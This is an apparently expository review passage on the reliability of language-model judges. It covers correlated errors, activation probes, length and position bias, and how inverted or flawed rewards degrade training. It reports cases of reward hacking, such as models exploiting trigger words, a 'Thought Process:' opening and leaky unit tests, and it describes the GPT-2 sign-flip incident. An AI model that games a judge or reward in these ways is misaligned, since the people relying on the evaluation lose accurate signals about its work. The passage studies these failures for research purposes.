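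In practice, errors are strongly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* took repeated votes from one model at a time on LLMBar. The correlation between errors was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models, so extra votes hardly changed the accuracy, and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. One would expect a single model to make very similar errors each time, but panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent voting would predict.

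Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a more varied panel of nine judges from seven families. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, φ was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 92.7 per cent of pairs, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 99.5 per cent. The best single judge was right on 95.5 per cent. This comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because identifying the best judge requires labels, but weighting the votes by each judge's known accuracy still left the panel at 92.7 per cent.

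Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. In a separate test, where judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges each came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's value fell from 2.18 independent votes to 1.93. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

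Judges of different designs can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the decision model Jev, which writes no text, with three language models that write an explanation. All of them judged single answers against written criteria. In the main tests, from September 2026, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0 per cent of their verdicts on its most confident errors, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if errors were independent. For another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent.

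Some of these "errors" may be disagreements about how to use the rating scale. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower average ratings than people did, and the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, a more capable judge might not agree with the labels any better.

### When a reference answer or another judge helps

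A second judge helps only if it is right on the pairs the first gets wrong, and its overall accuracy only partly predicts this. Rao and Callison-Burch tried passing a decision model's less certain verdicts to a language model. Even with the best possible threshold, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. More expensive language models repeated many of the same errors, and using them gained at most 1.7 points over the best single judge.

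A much stronger judge can correct a weak one, but then the weak judge may be unnecessary. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Qwen3-4B alone scored 61.7 per cent on LLMBar, and 89.7 per cent after debating each pair with GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0 per cent. The debate figure is uncertain because the program counted any unreadable verdict in the first round as a vote for answer A.

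A reference answer from an answer key, or from a model that can solve the problem, gives the judge information it lacks, as GPT-4's references did for Prometheus on LLMBar. A reference that the judge writes itself may repeat its mistake. When Jin and colleagues had models answer a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, 79.0 per cent of the new answers matched the old error or were compatible with it. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o's score rose from 50.9 to 56.6 per cent when the prompt had it write its own answer first, but that prompt also asked it to analyse both candidate answers, which may have caused some of the gain.

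Reasoning before the verdict gives a judge another chance to notice its error, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' tests on MATH500, reasoning first reduced how often Qwen2.5-32B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one from 71.0 to 56.2 per cent. Roytburg and colleagues compared judges' preference for their own wrong answers with their preference for other models' wrong answers. Reasoning did not consistently reduce the difference, and for Qwen models it seemed to increase it. In Kohli's sentence test, step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors slightly more alike.

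Jin and colleagues had some success with a narrower question. When a model had accepted an answer, they had it solve the problem again without seeing that answer. If the two answers differed, they asked what visible detail would decide between them, such as which side of the body a finding was on. A fresh run of the model then looked for that detail without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the observation into a verdict. The method caught 23.9 per cent of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also rejected 12.1 per cent of the correct ones. It can't catch an error that the model repeats in its second attempt, because there is no disagreement to check.

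## What the activations of fifty judges show when the verdict is wrong

A judge that would have made the same mistake itself probably lacks the information needed to pick the right answer, but another judge might have that information in its internal computation and still give the wrong verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for it in 50 open-weight judges' activations, the numbers a model computes between reading its input and producing its output. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the wrong answer tends to look better, the judges' verdicts were right 45.6 per cent of the time after averaging over both answer orders. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations was right 84.6 per cent of the time. Some of that accuracy came from answer length, but the classifier was still right 68.6 per cent of the time after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other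 surface features.

### Why removing position bias lowered the score

The judges scored 48.3 per cent when they saw each pair in only one order, so order averaging lowered their score by 2.7 points. Order averaging usually helps, and on the easy pairs of RewardBench it raised the same judges' average from 69.0 to 81.5 per cent.

On LLMBar, position bias had been masking a length bias. Suppose a judge gives 2 points to whichever answer comes first and 1 point to the longer answer, and ignores everything else. In a single order it always picks the first answer, so it scores 50 per cent if the better answer comes first half the time. If we average its points over both orders before taking a verdict, the position points cancel and the judge always picks the longer answer. The shorter answer is right in about 80 per cent of these pairs, so the judge's score drops to 20 per cent. Real judges also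 respond to content, and their biases vary, so their average score fell much less.

### How the probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. Mukherjee and Sitaram used the numbers at the point where the judge is about to give its verdict:

1. They ran the judge on each pair in both orders and saved these numbers from every layer.
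2. They combined the two orders so that position bias cancelled.
3. They reduced the result to a few dozen numbers. In one version, they applied the model's own output step to each layer, which gives one number per layer for the verdict the judge would reach if it stopped there. In the other, they compressed the raw activations to 48 numbers.
4. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the human label from these numbers.
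5. They tested it on pairs left out of the fitting, rotating through five parts of the data.

With σ as in the reward-model loss, the probe's prediction is

P(A is better) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the numbers from step 3 and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For a judge with 40 layers, the layer-by-layer version has only 41 parameters. The judge itself does not change.

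On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the layer-by-layer probe scored 75.8 per cent and beat the verdicts of all 50 judges. The probe on compressed activations scored 84.6 per cent. Training mattered, because averaging the layers' verdicts without it gave 46.1 per cent. Reversing every judge's verdict would give only 54.4 per cent, so the probe had learned to do more than reverse verdicts.

The probe and the judge are not on quite equal terms, because the probe trains on labelled pairs from LLMBar and the judge gets none. The probe can therefore learn anything that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in that particular set.

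### Whether the probe only learned that shorter is better

Length is the most obvious feature for a probe to learn. A rule that always picks the shorter answer beats the layer-by-layer probe and scores within five points of the other probe.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, one order | 48.3% |
| Judge's verdict, order averaging | 45.6% |
| Always pick the shorter answer | 79.9% |
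| Probe on compressed activations | 84.6% |
| Same probe, surface features removed | 68.6% |
| Same probe, surface features removed and labels shuffled | 50.7% |

*Accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, averaged over 50 judges, from Mukherjee and Sitaram.*

The researchers estimated how the activations vary with nine measured surface features, including length, position and formatting. They subtracted that variation and trained the probe on what was left. They also trained a probe on shuffled labels to measure how well it would do if the activations held no information about the right answer. The probe trained on real labels did better for every judge.

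On a subset of pairs in which length gave no clue to the right answer, the probe scored 68.4 per cent and the order-averaged verdicts scored 48.2 per cent. Because the verdicts were still no better than guesses, length bias may explain why the judges score below 50 per cent, but not why they fail to score above it.

These controls don't rule out every shortcut. Regression removes only the linear effect of the nine features, and the right and wrong answers differ in other ways. In LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, for instance, the right answer usually came from a weak model, so a probe could score well by detecting which answer that model wrote. The controls may also remove too much, because length and correctness are so closely related in this set that removing the effect of length also removes some of the information about correctness.

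In an earlier and harder test, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes only on LLMBar's ordinary pairs and then tested them on the adversarial ones (*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*). These probes could not have learned shortcuts such as "shorter is better" or "the weak model is right" from the adversarial pairs. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probes still lost accuracy on the adversarial pairs, but on all but one subset they lost much less than the model's prompted verdicts did. This makes it more likely that the activations hold some information about which answer follows the instruction.

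Maiya and colleagues built their probes differently. They gave the model the same comparison twice, once ending with "Choice 1" as the better answer and once with "Choice 2", and subtracted one set of activations from the other to cancel out whatever the two prompts have in common. A probe can then learn from labels, or it can use the direction along which these differences vary most, which requires no labels. The label-free version beat prompting in all but one of their tests. However, the sign of that direction is arbitrary, so someone still has to determine which end means "better", and a mistake would invert every verdict.

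### Whether the judge uses the information

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label. It does not show that those activations affect the verdict, or that the judge used the information to decide. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim to have shown that the activations contain the information and affect the verdict, but not that the judge used the information.

The researchers used a method called patching on 41 judges to test how each layer's activations influence the verdict. They ran the judge on a pair with the answers swapped, copied one layer's activations into a run with the original order, and let the remaining layers finish. If the verdict changed, that layer's activations were enough to determine it. The earliest layer at which this worked was typically about 58 per cent of the way through the network, an approximate figure because the researchers tried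 only ten depths, with 8 to 12 pairs for each judge. Applying the output step to each layer did not reveal the final verdict until 91 per cent of the way through.

Patching replaces all the activations at one point, including any information they hold about length and position, so it doesn't show that the pattern found by the probe affects the verdict. The depth at which patching worked also did not predict how much a judge gained from the probe (rank correlation 0.06). A judge could hold information about which answer is better without using it.

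Independent evidence suggests that errors can enter late in the network. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model's judgement changes with the format of the answer. Gemma 3 12B, for example, gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In five models, the researchers found a group of components in the middle and late layers that contributed to judgements in both formats, and separate components near the output for each format. Disabling the shared group ruined the models' judgements, but in four of the five models it damaged factual knowledge less than disabling a random group of the same size did. The study was designed to explain inconsistency between formats, not disagreement with people, and a shared evaluation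 can still be wrong.

### A score for how well length predicts the label

The probe helped much more on some test sets than on others. To predict where it would help, Mukherjee and Sitaram define a surface-confound score, the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the lengths of the two answers. A score near 50 per cent means that length does not help predict the label. Calculating the score requires a small labelled sample but no access to the judge.

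| Test set | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, order averaging | Probe | Gain over one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 22 points |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 28 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 18 |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 6 |
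| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 6 |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 1 |

*Averages over 50 judges, from Mukherjee and Sitaram. The probe is the layer-by-layer version. PKU-SafeRLHF contains safety preferences, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.*

The rank correlation between the score and the probe's gain is 0.90. If the two were unrelated, a correlation this strong would appear in about one in 200 random orderings. Scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run, with a correlation of 0.95, although both runs used the same eight test sets.

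Part of this correlation is expected, because a probe can score well by picking up length from the activations when length predicts the label. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predict 98 per cent of the labels. After the researchers removed those features, the probe beat its shuffled-label version by only 8.6 points, so most of its advantage on that benchmark may have nothing to do with content.

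A high surface-confound score also does not mean that judges are inverted. RewardBench 2 has the highest score of the eight, yet the judges are right on 68.4 per cent of its pairs with order averaging. The classifier learns from the labels whether longer or shorter answers tend to be right, so its accuracy is the same in both cases, but the direction matters a great deal for a judge. The judge in the earlier example follows length 70 per cent of the time, preferring longer answers, and otherwise judges content with 80 per cent accuracy. It scores 80 per cent when the longer answer is right in 80 per cent of pairs, but 38 per cent when the shorter answer is right in 80 per cent of pairs, even though the surface-confound score is 80 per cent in both sets.

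Length can also predict the label because of how the wrong answers were made. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives each question in most parts of the set one right answer and three wrong ones. Some of the wrong ones came from telling a model to add subtle errors or having it answer a slightly different question. Methods like these may leave a difference in length that a classifier can detect, whether or not judges respond to it. To find out whether a judge is at risk, we need to know whether the labels favour longer or shorter answers, and which the judge favours.

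### Where the probe did not help

On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the probe did slightly worse than order averaging, which needs no labels. Judges tend to fail on JudgeBench questions they can't answer themselves, so the information was most likely missing from their activations, though a more powerful probe might have found something.

The probe also gave no advantage on two sets of answers in Indian languages, where the judge scores one answer at a time against written criteria. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because a judge that sees only one answer cannot favour it over another for its length or position. But the result only weakly supports their explanation, because the judges' own scores had about zero correlation with the human scores on both sets, which left the probe plenty of room to improve on them. Either the judges could not assess these answers at all, or the 80 human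 scores per set were too few or too noisy to show that they could.

A probe trained on one test set also tends to fail on another. When the researchers applied a probe trained on LLMBar to RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 29 points. Probes trained on seven of the sets and tested on the eighth beat the judge's verdict on only one of the eight sets. We would expect this if much of what the probes learn is specific to each set. Maiya and colleagues had more success moving probes between tasks, such as from judging summaries to choosing the ending of a story. This may be because subtracting the activations for two nearly identical prompts removes more of what is specific to a task.

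Training a probe on 49 judges and applying it to the remaining one worked a little better. This raised the remaining judge's agreement with the LLMBar labels by 8 points on average, without using any labels for that judge's own activations. Agreement did not improve on JudgeBench and fell by 3 points on RewardBench 2.

### Repairs with the same number of labels

Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the probe with simpler repairs on six judges and four test sets, with 256 human labels available to each method.

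| Repair | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.8% |
| Majority vote over five samples | 58.1% |
| Order averaging | 60.0% |
| Prompt to ignore length and position | 61.7% |
| Probe | 68.2% |

*Accuracy over LLMBar, RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, from Mukherjee and Sitaram.*

The probe beat the other methods only on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where it led by 17 to 21 points. It trailed them by 1 to 5 points on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena. Repeated sampling hardly helped, as in the earlier tests of majority voting. Telling the judge to ignore length and position did not reliably make it do so.

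Comparing the repairs at an equal budget favours the probe, because it is the only one in the table that uses labels. The length-only classifier would be a fairer comparison. With labels from the same sets, it scored 80 per cent on LLMBar and 96 on RewardBench 2, higher than the layer-by-layer probe on both. It would be useless as a judge on any set where length doesn't predict the label, so a high score on these two sets is little evidence that a method can judge answers.

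Fine-tuning does use the labels. The researchers tried LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Method | LLMBar | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | 43.7% | 54.7% | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Probe | 77.4% | 53.7% | 59.2% | 63.4% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 88.1% | 53.7% | 75.3% | 72.4% |

*Averages over four judges, each with 256 labels, from Mukherjee and Sitaram.*

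LoRA beat the probe by 9 points on average, and the probe made the safety verdicts worse. Neither method helped on JudgeBench. LoRA may have learned the link between length and the label in LLMBar too, since this comparison did not control for length.

Retraining all the weights of a judge with 24 billion parameters on 3,349 labels lowered its accuracy on 590 test pairs from 70.0 to 65.9 per cent. The probe, with the same number of labels, scored 75.3. The retrained judge's accuracy fell from 71.6 to 56.9 per cent on safety pairs but rose slightly on the rest, from 69.0 to 71.5. The researchers used standard settings and did not tune them, so we can infer little from this about what careful retraining could achieve.

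Maiya and colleagues found that probes beat both LoRA and full retraining on Gemma 2 models with the same number of examples. The two studies differ in their tasks, probes and training settings, so it's not clear which result is more typical. A probe takes less compute to train and less space to store, but it needs access to the judge's activations, which companies that sell models through an interface don't usually provide.

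### Removing position and length bias from inside the judge

Researchers can also edit the activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for the attention heads that carry position bias. An attention head is a component that copies information from one part of the text to another. Disabling the few most influential heads reduced position bias by 33 to 54 per cent, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3 per cent. Heads chosen on one test set reduced the bias by 51 per cent on others, so their effect was not limited to the set used to find them.

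Each judge's activations contain a direction that tracks how long an answer is. Removing the part of the activations along that direction changed the measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, apparently a slight overcorrection. But removing length bias alone did not raise agreement with people.

Even if length bias pushes judges below chance, removing it may not raise their accuracy much. On the pairs balanced for length, the judges scored 48.2 per cent, only 2.6 points above their score on all the adversarial pairs. Without a length difference, a judge has one less reason to choose the wrong answer but may still be unable to identify the right one. It may also rely on another feature that favours the wrong answer, such as a confident tone.

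*One Bias After Another* removed a length direction from five reward models in much the same way. This reduced their length bias, but mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Several of the newer models penalised long answers, probably because their developers had tried to remove the usual preference for length. A correction that always favours shorter answers would make such models worse.

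Shinoda and colleagues found that subtracting the estimated effect of length raised FsfairX's accuracy on the original RewardBench from 86.7 to 90.1 per cent. FsfairX had a strong length bias, scoring 95.1 per cent when the right answer was longer and 77.9 per cent when it was shorter. The same correction did not improve GRM's accuracy, which was about 90 per cent whether the right answer was longer or shorter. Removing length bias seems to help when the bias is strong and the model is otherwise good at judging content. The judges on LLMBar's adversarial pairs had a strong length bias but were not otherwise good at judging content.

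Correcting one bias can also shift the problem to another feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a length penalty made a model's answers shorter during training, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The paper proves that no score calculated on a fixed test set can always distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved to another feature. Telling them apart requires examining the answers produced by optimising for the corrected reward.

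### Length-controlled win rates

Before anyone edited activations, researchers used statistics to correct for length. AlpacaEval is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the test was easy to manipulate. The baseline model won 22.9 per cent of comparisons with its own normal answers when told to be concise, and 64.3 per cent when told to give as much detail as possible.

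Their repair is a logistic regression fitted to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(d) + instruction term)

The model term is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and tanh levels off, so very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

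Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and φ is 1. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the judge picks the model's answer 68 per cent of the time. With the length term set to zero, the win rate is 50 per cent.

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9 per cent for concise answers to 51.6 per cent for detailed ones. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement could be partly due to chance (p = 0.07), and Arena's voters may also have a length bias.

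The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. A simple version of the regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. Limiting the size of φ reduced this to 12.2 per cent.

A length-controlled win rate adjusts the totals without changing any verdict, so it can improve a ranking of models but can't supply better labels for individual pairs. It also treats the whole effect of length as bias, even when a model's longer answers are better because they are more complete. And it corrects only for features that somebody has thought to measure, so setting the length term to zero won't help if a judge prefers wrong answers for their confident tone.

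## What happens when a model is trained on an inverted judge

A statistical correction can repair a ranking after the judge has given all its verdicts, but in training each verdict changes the model. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculated when training starts to make a model worse. When they trained a small model with a reward slightly worse than random, the share of programming problems it solved fell from about 12.8 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Their theory assumes random errors, but real judges also make systematic ones, which can harm a model even when the judge is right more often than wrong.

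### From a verdict to a change in the model

A common way to train a model on a judge's preference labels is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. Let u be the increase in the log-probability of the winning answer since then, minus the increase for the losing answer. The loss is

−log σ(βu)

This is the reward-model loss from earlier, with βu in place of the difference in scores and β a constant. At the start, u is zero for every pair, so every label pushes equally hard, and a wrong label pushes in the opposite direction to a right one. If a fraction a of the labels are right and the errors are random, the average first push is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 times as strong as with perfect labels. The push is therefore half as strong when 75 per cent of the labels are right, and a fifth as strong and in the wrong direction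 when 40 per cent are right.

In reinforcement learning, a widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight.
2. The judge gives each answer a reward, here 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
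4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose four of the eight answers are right, and the judge accepts one right answer and three wrong ones. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so accepted answers get an advantage of +1 and rejected ones get −1. The average advantage is −0.5 for right answers and +0.5 for wrong ones, so the update makes wrong answers more likely.

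### Why the sign of J decides the direction

Youden's index, J, is the share of right answers the judge accepts (the true-positive rate, T) minus the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false-positive rate, F). A perfect judge has a J of 1, one that guesses has 0, and the judge in the example has 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

Let p be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a prompt. The mean reward is then T(1 − p) + Fp, which equals T − Jp. If s is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

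right answers: (T − mean reward) / s

wrong answers: (F − mean reward) / s

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the mean and leaves a gap of (T − F) / s, or J / s. In the example, the gap is −0.5 / 0.5 = −1.

The next step is to find how this gap changes p. Rad and colleagues write p as σ(z), where z is a number that training adjusts. Raising z slightly changes the log-probability of a wrong answer at a rate of 1 − p, and of a right answer at a rate of −p. GRPO weights these rates by the advantages, so on average z moves in proportion to −p(1 − p)J / s. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate η, this gives

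rate of change of p = −η × (J / s) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model sometimes gives right answers and sometimes wrong ones. The sign of J therefore decides what happens:

- **J above zero:** wrong answers become rarer and eventually die out.
- **J equal to zero:** there is no systematic change, only random drift.
- **J below zero:** wrong answers become more common and eventually take over.

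If J is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change the final result. With a J of 0.5, for instance, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's answers become less like those of the original model. With this penalty, p settles between 0 and 1. If J is negative, p settles above its original value, so the penalty limits the damage but can't make an inverted judge useful. With the penalty, random errors can also lower the final accuracy when J is positive, because the value where p settles depends on J.

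### The Python experiment

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests and then flipped some of the results at random to get the J they wanted. They trained for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty and ran each setting five times.

| J | Right programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved after training | Change |
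|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

*Share of 594 unseen problems solved at the first attempt, from Rad and colleagues.*

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The formula also explains why the two rewards with a J of 0.3 gave different results. At the start of training, about 87 per cent of the model's programs were wrong. One reward accepts none of the wrong programs, so it is nearly always zero, which makes s small and J / s about 1.6 at the start. The other accepts 70 per cent of them, so s is larger and J / s starts at only about 0.7.

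Scaled from the gains at 0.3, the equation predicts a loss of about half a point at −0.1, but the model lost nearly everything. Rad and colleagues suggest this was partly because the training software gave no reward to programs that ran past the length limit, even correct ones, which could have lowered J further as the model's answers got longer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a negative J does harm, but we can't infer from it how fast a judge with a J of −0.1 would ruin a model in general.

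### Converting pairwise accuracy into J

Suppose a judge compares one right and one wrong answer, and the winner gets a reward of 1. The right answer wins with probability a, the judge's accuracy, and the wrong one wins with probability 1 − a. Therefore

J = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

Mukherjee and Sitaram found an average accuracy of 45.6 per cent on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, which gives a J of −0.088. That is close to the −0.1 that wrecked Qwen2.5-3B, but it applies only to pairs built to mislead. LLaMA-2-70B has a J of −0.35 on the adversarial pairs and 0.54 on the natural ones, so its average J would be negative only if more than about 61 per cent of the training pairs resembled the adversarial ones.

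The conversion between accuracy and J works because a judge that must choose between a right and a wrong answer makes both kinds of error equally often. It can fail for a judge that grades single answers. If 90 per cent of the answers are wrong, a judge that rejects every answer is 90 per cent accurate but has a J of zero.

### When a positive average is not enough

GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own J. A judge with a J of 0.6 on four fifths of the prompts and −0.4 on the rest has an average J of 0.4, but the equation predicts that the model will get worse on the remaining fifth.

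The equation treats each prompt separately, but a real model can apply what it learns on one prompt to another. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a test of this with a related algorithm. The experimenters reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, so J was −1 on those questions and averaged 0.2 overall. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30 per cent of the questions had reversed rewards, even though J averaged 0.4.

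The theory also assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose instead that it accepts 80 per cent of right answers, every wrong answer that opens with a confident summary, and 10 per cent of other wrong answers. If 1 per cent of wrong answers open with a confident summary, the judge accepts 10.9 per cent of wrong answers overall, and J is 0.69. But training makes these answers more common because they receive a higher average reward than right answers. J falls to zero when they make up about 78 per cent of wrong answers, and to −0.2 when they make up all of them.

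Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, produced this effect deliberately in arithmetic tasks. When the reward also accepted any answer containing the trigger word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a correct reward. When the trigger was an answer that began with "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3 per cent. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A model judge can be exploited in the same way. After one model was trained against a judge that tended to accept answers with typical reasoning openings, 94 per cent of its outputs were "Thought Process:".

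A judge can also get worse as the answers it sees improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier (a program or model that checks answers) that, working without a reference answer, rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 per cent of those from stronger ones. J can't be higher than the share of wrong answers a judge rejects, so it was at most 0.17 for the stronger models. The comparison was between existing models, not stages of one model's training, so it shows only that J could fall in this way during training. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, make a similar point about choosing pairs to label. A judge's biases may cancel out on the pairs used to calibrate it but not on a different mix of pairs. Training changes the mix too, since the model starts to write different answers.

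Even a fairly accurate judge can therefore be too poor to train on. The survey also reports that judges with 81 per cent accuracy or less left the model worse than it started, while those with at least 92 per cent improved it. An accuracy of 81 per cent corresponds to a J of 0.62 if both kinds of error are equally common.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Systematic errors don't always do much harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a real verifier's errors instead of adding artificial ones. MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of these tasks, using the original tests as the reward in one version and about 105 extra tests per task in the other.

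On tasks with leaky tests, 45.9 per cent of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the extra ones, compared with 2.1 per cent on the other tasks. In some groups, every program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that were probably wrong. Across three model families, this happened in 11.9 to 13.9 per cent of the groups in which any program passed. Some of these programs were correct and the extra tests were wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 such programs from the Qwen model and found that about 48 per cent were definitely wrong.

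The model trained on the original tests earned 8.4 points more reward than the model trained on the extra tests, but after 400 steps it scored 0.2 points lower on unseen problems. Zhang could rule out a difference larger than about 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow during training, even when Zhang trained two other model families for 800 steps.

Zhang places these tests well inside the region where J is positive and the theory predicts that wrong answers will not take over. The kind of error probably matters too. The trained models wrote the same kinds of wrong program as the untrained ones, and Zhang found no trick they had learned for passing the tests. A judge that overrates long or confident answers is more dangerous, because a model can make almost any answer longer or more confident.

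The average difference was small, but training on the original tests could still have hurt performance on particular tasks. On unseen tasks with leaky tests, the Qwen model did 1.6 points worse after this training. But a second model family did 1.4 points better, so there is no consistent evidence of harm. All the models were small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find weaknesses that these missed.

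### Training on the verdicts of a misled judge

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested preference training directly. They labelled pairs from LLMBar's adversarial set in three ways, using the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, a probe trained on the judge's activations, and the human labels. They then trained small models on each set of labels with DPO and measured how well each model's preferences matched the human labels on 80 other pairs.

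| Source of the labels | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts | 46.3% | 62.5% |
| Probe | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Humans | 82.5% | 86.3% |

*Accuracy on held-out pairs, from Mukherjee and Sitaram.*

Mukherjee and Sitaram describe the 46.3 per cent as below chance, but it is 37 pairs out of 80, and random guessing would score that low or lower about 29 per cent of the time. The judge's labels were 53 per cent correct, so the judge was not inverted on the pairs it labelled. By the DPO formula, training on such labels starts in the right direction, with a gradient 6 per cent as strong as fully correct labels would give. The larger model's 62.5 per cent is above chance, which suggests that the verdicts contained some useful information.

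The smaller model's scores after training on the verdicts and on the probe's labels differ by 32 points, which is much too large a gap to be luck, so the choice of labels clearly mattered. But the models trained on the probe's labels may have learned little more than to pick the shorter answer, since always doing so would score about 80 per cent on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. On RewardBench 2, where the same judge is much better, the choice of labels made little difference. The smaller model scored 90.6 per cent with the judge's verdicts, 93.1 with the probe's labels and 96.0 with human labels.

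### A reward with the wrong sign

A much more strongly inverted reward has occurred by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue a text in a positive tone, using a reward model trained on human raters' choices. While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

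A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually produce incoherent text, but with both reversed, the model continued to write natural language while optimizing for the lowest ratings. Because the instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon produced only such text, whatever the prompt.

In this case the raters judged the text correctly. The more reliably they marked down explicit text, the more consistently the reversed reward trained the model to produce it. Reversing the verdicts of a judge with a J of 0.9 gives a J of −0.9, so an accurate judge with a sign error can do more damage than a weak judge that is slightly inverted.

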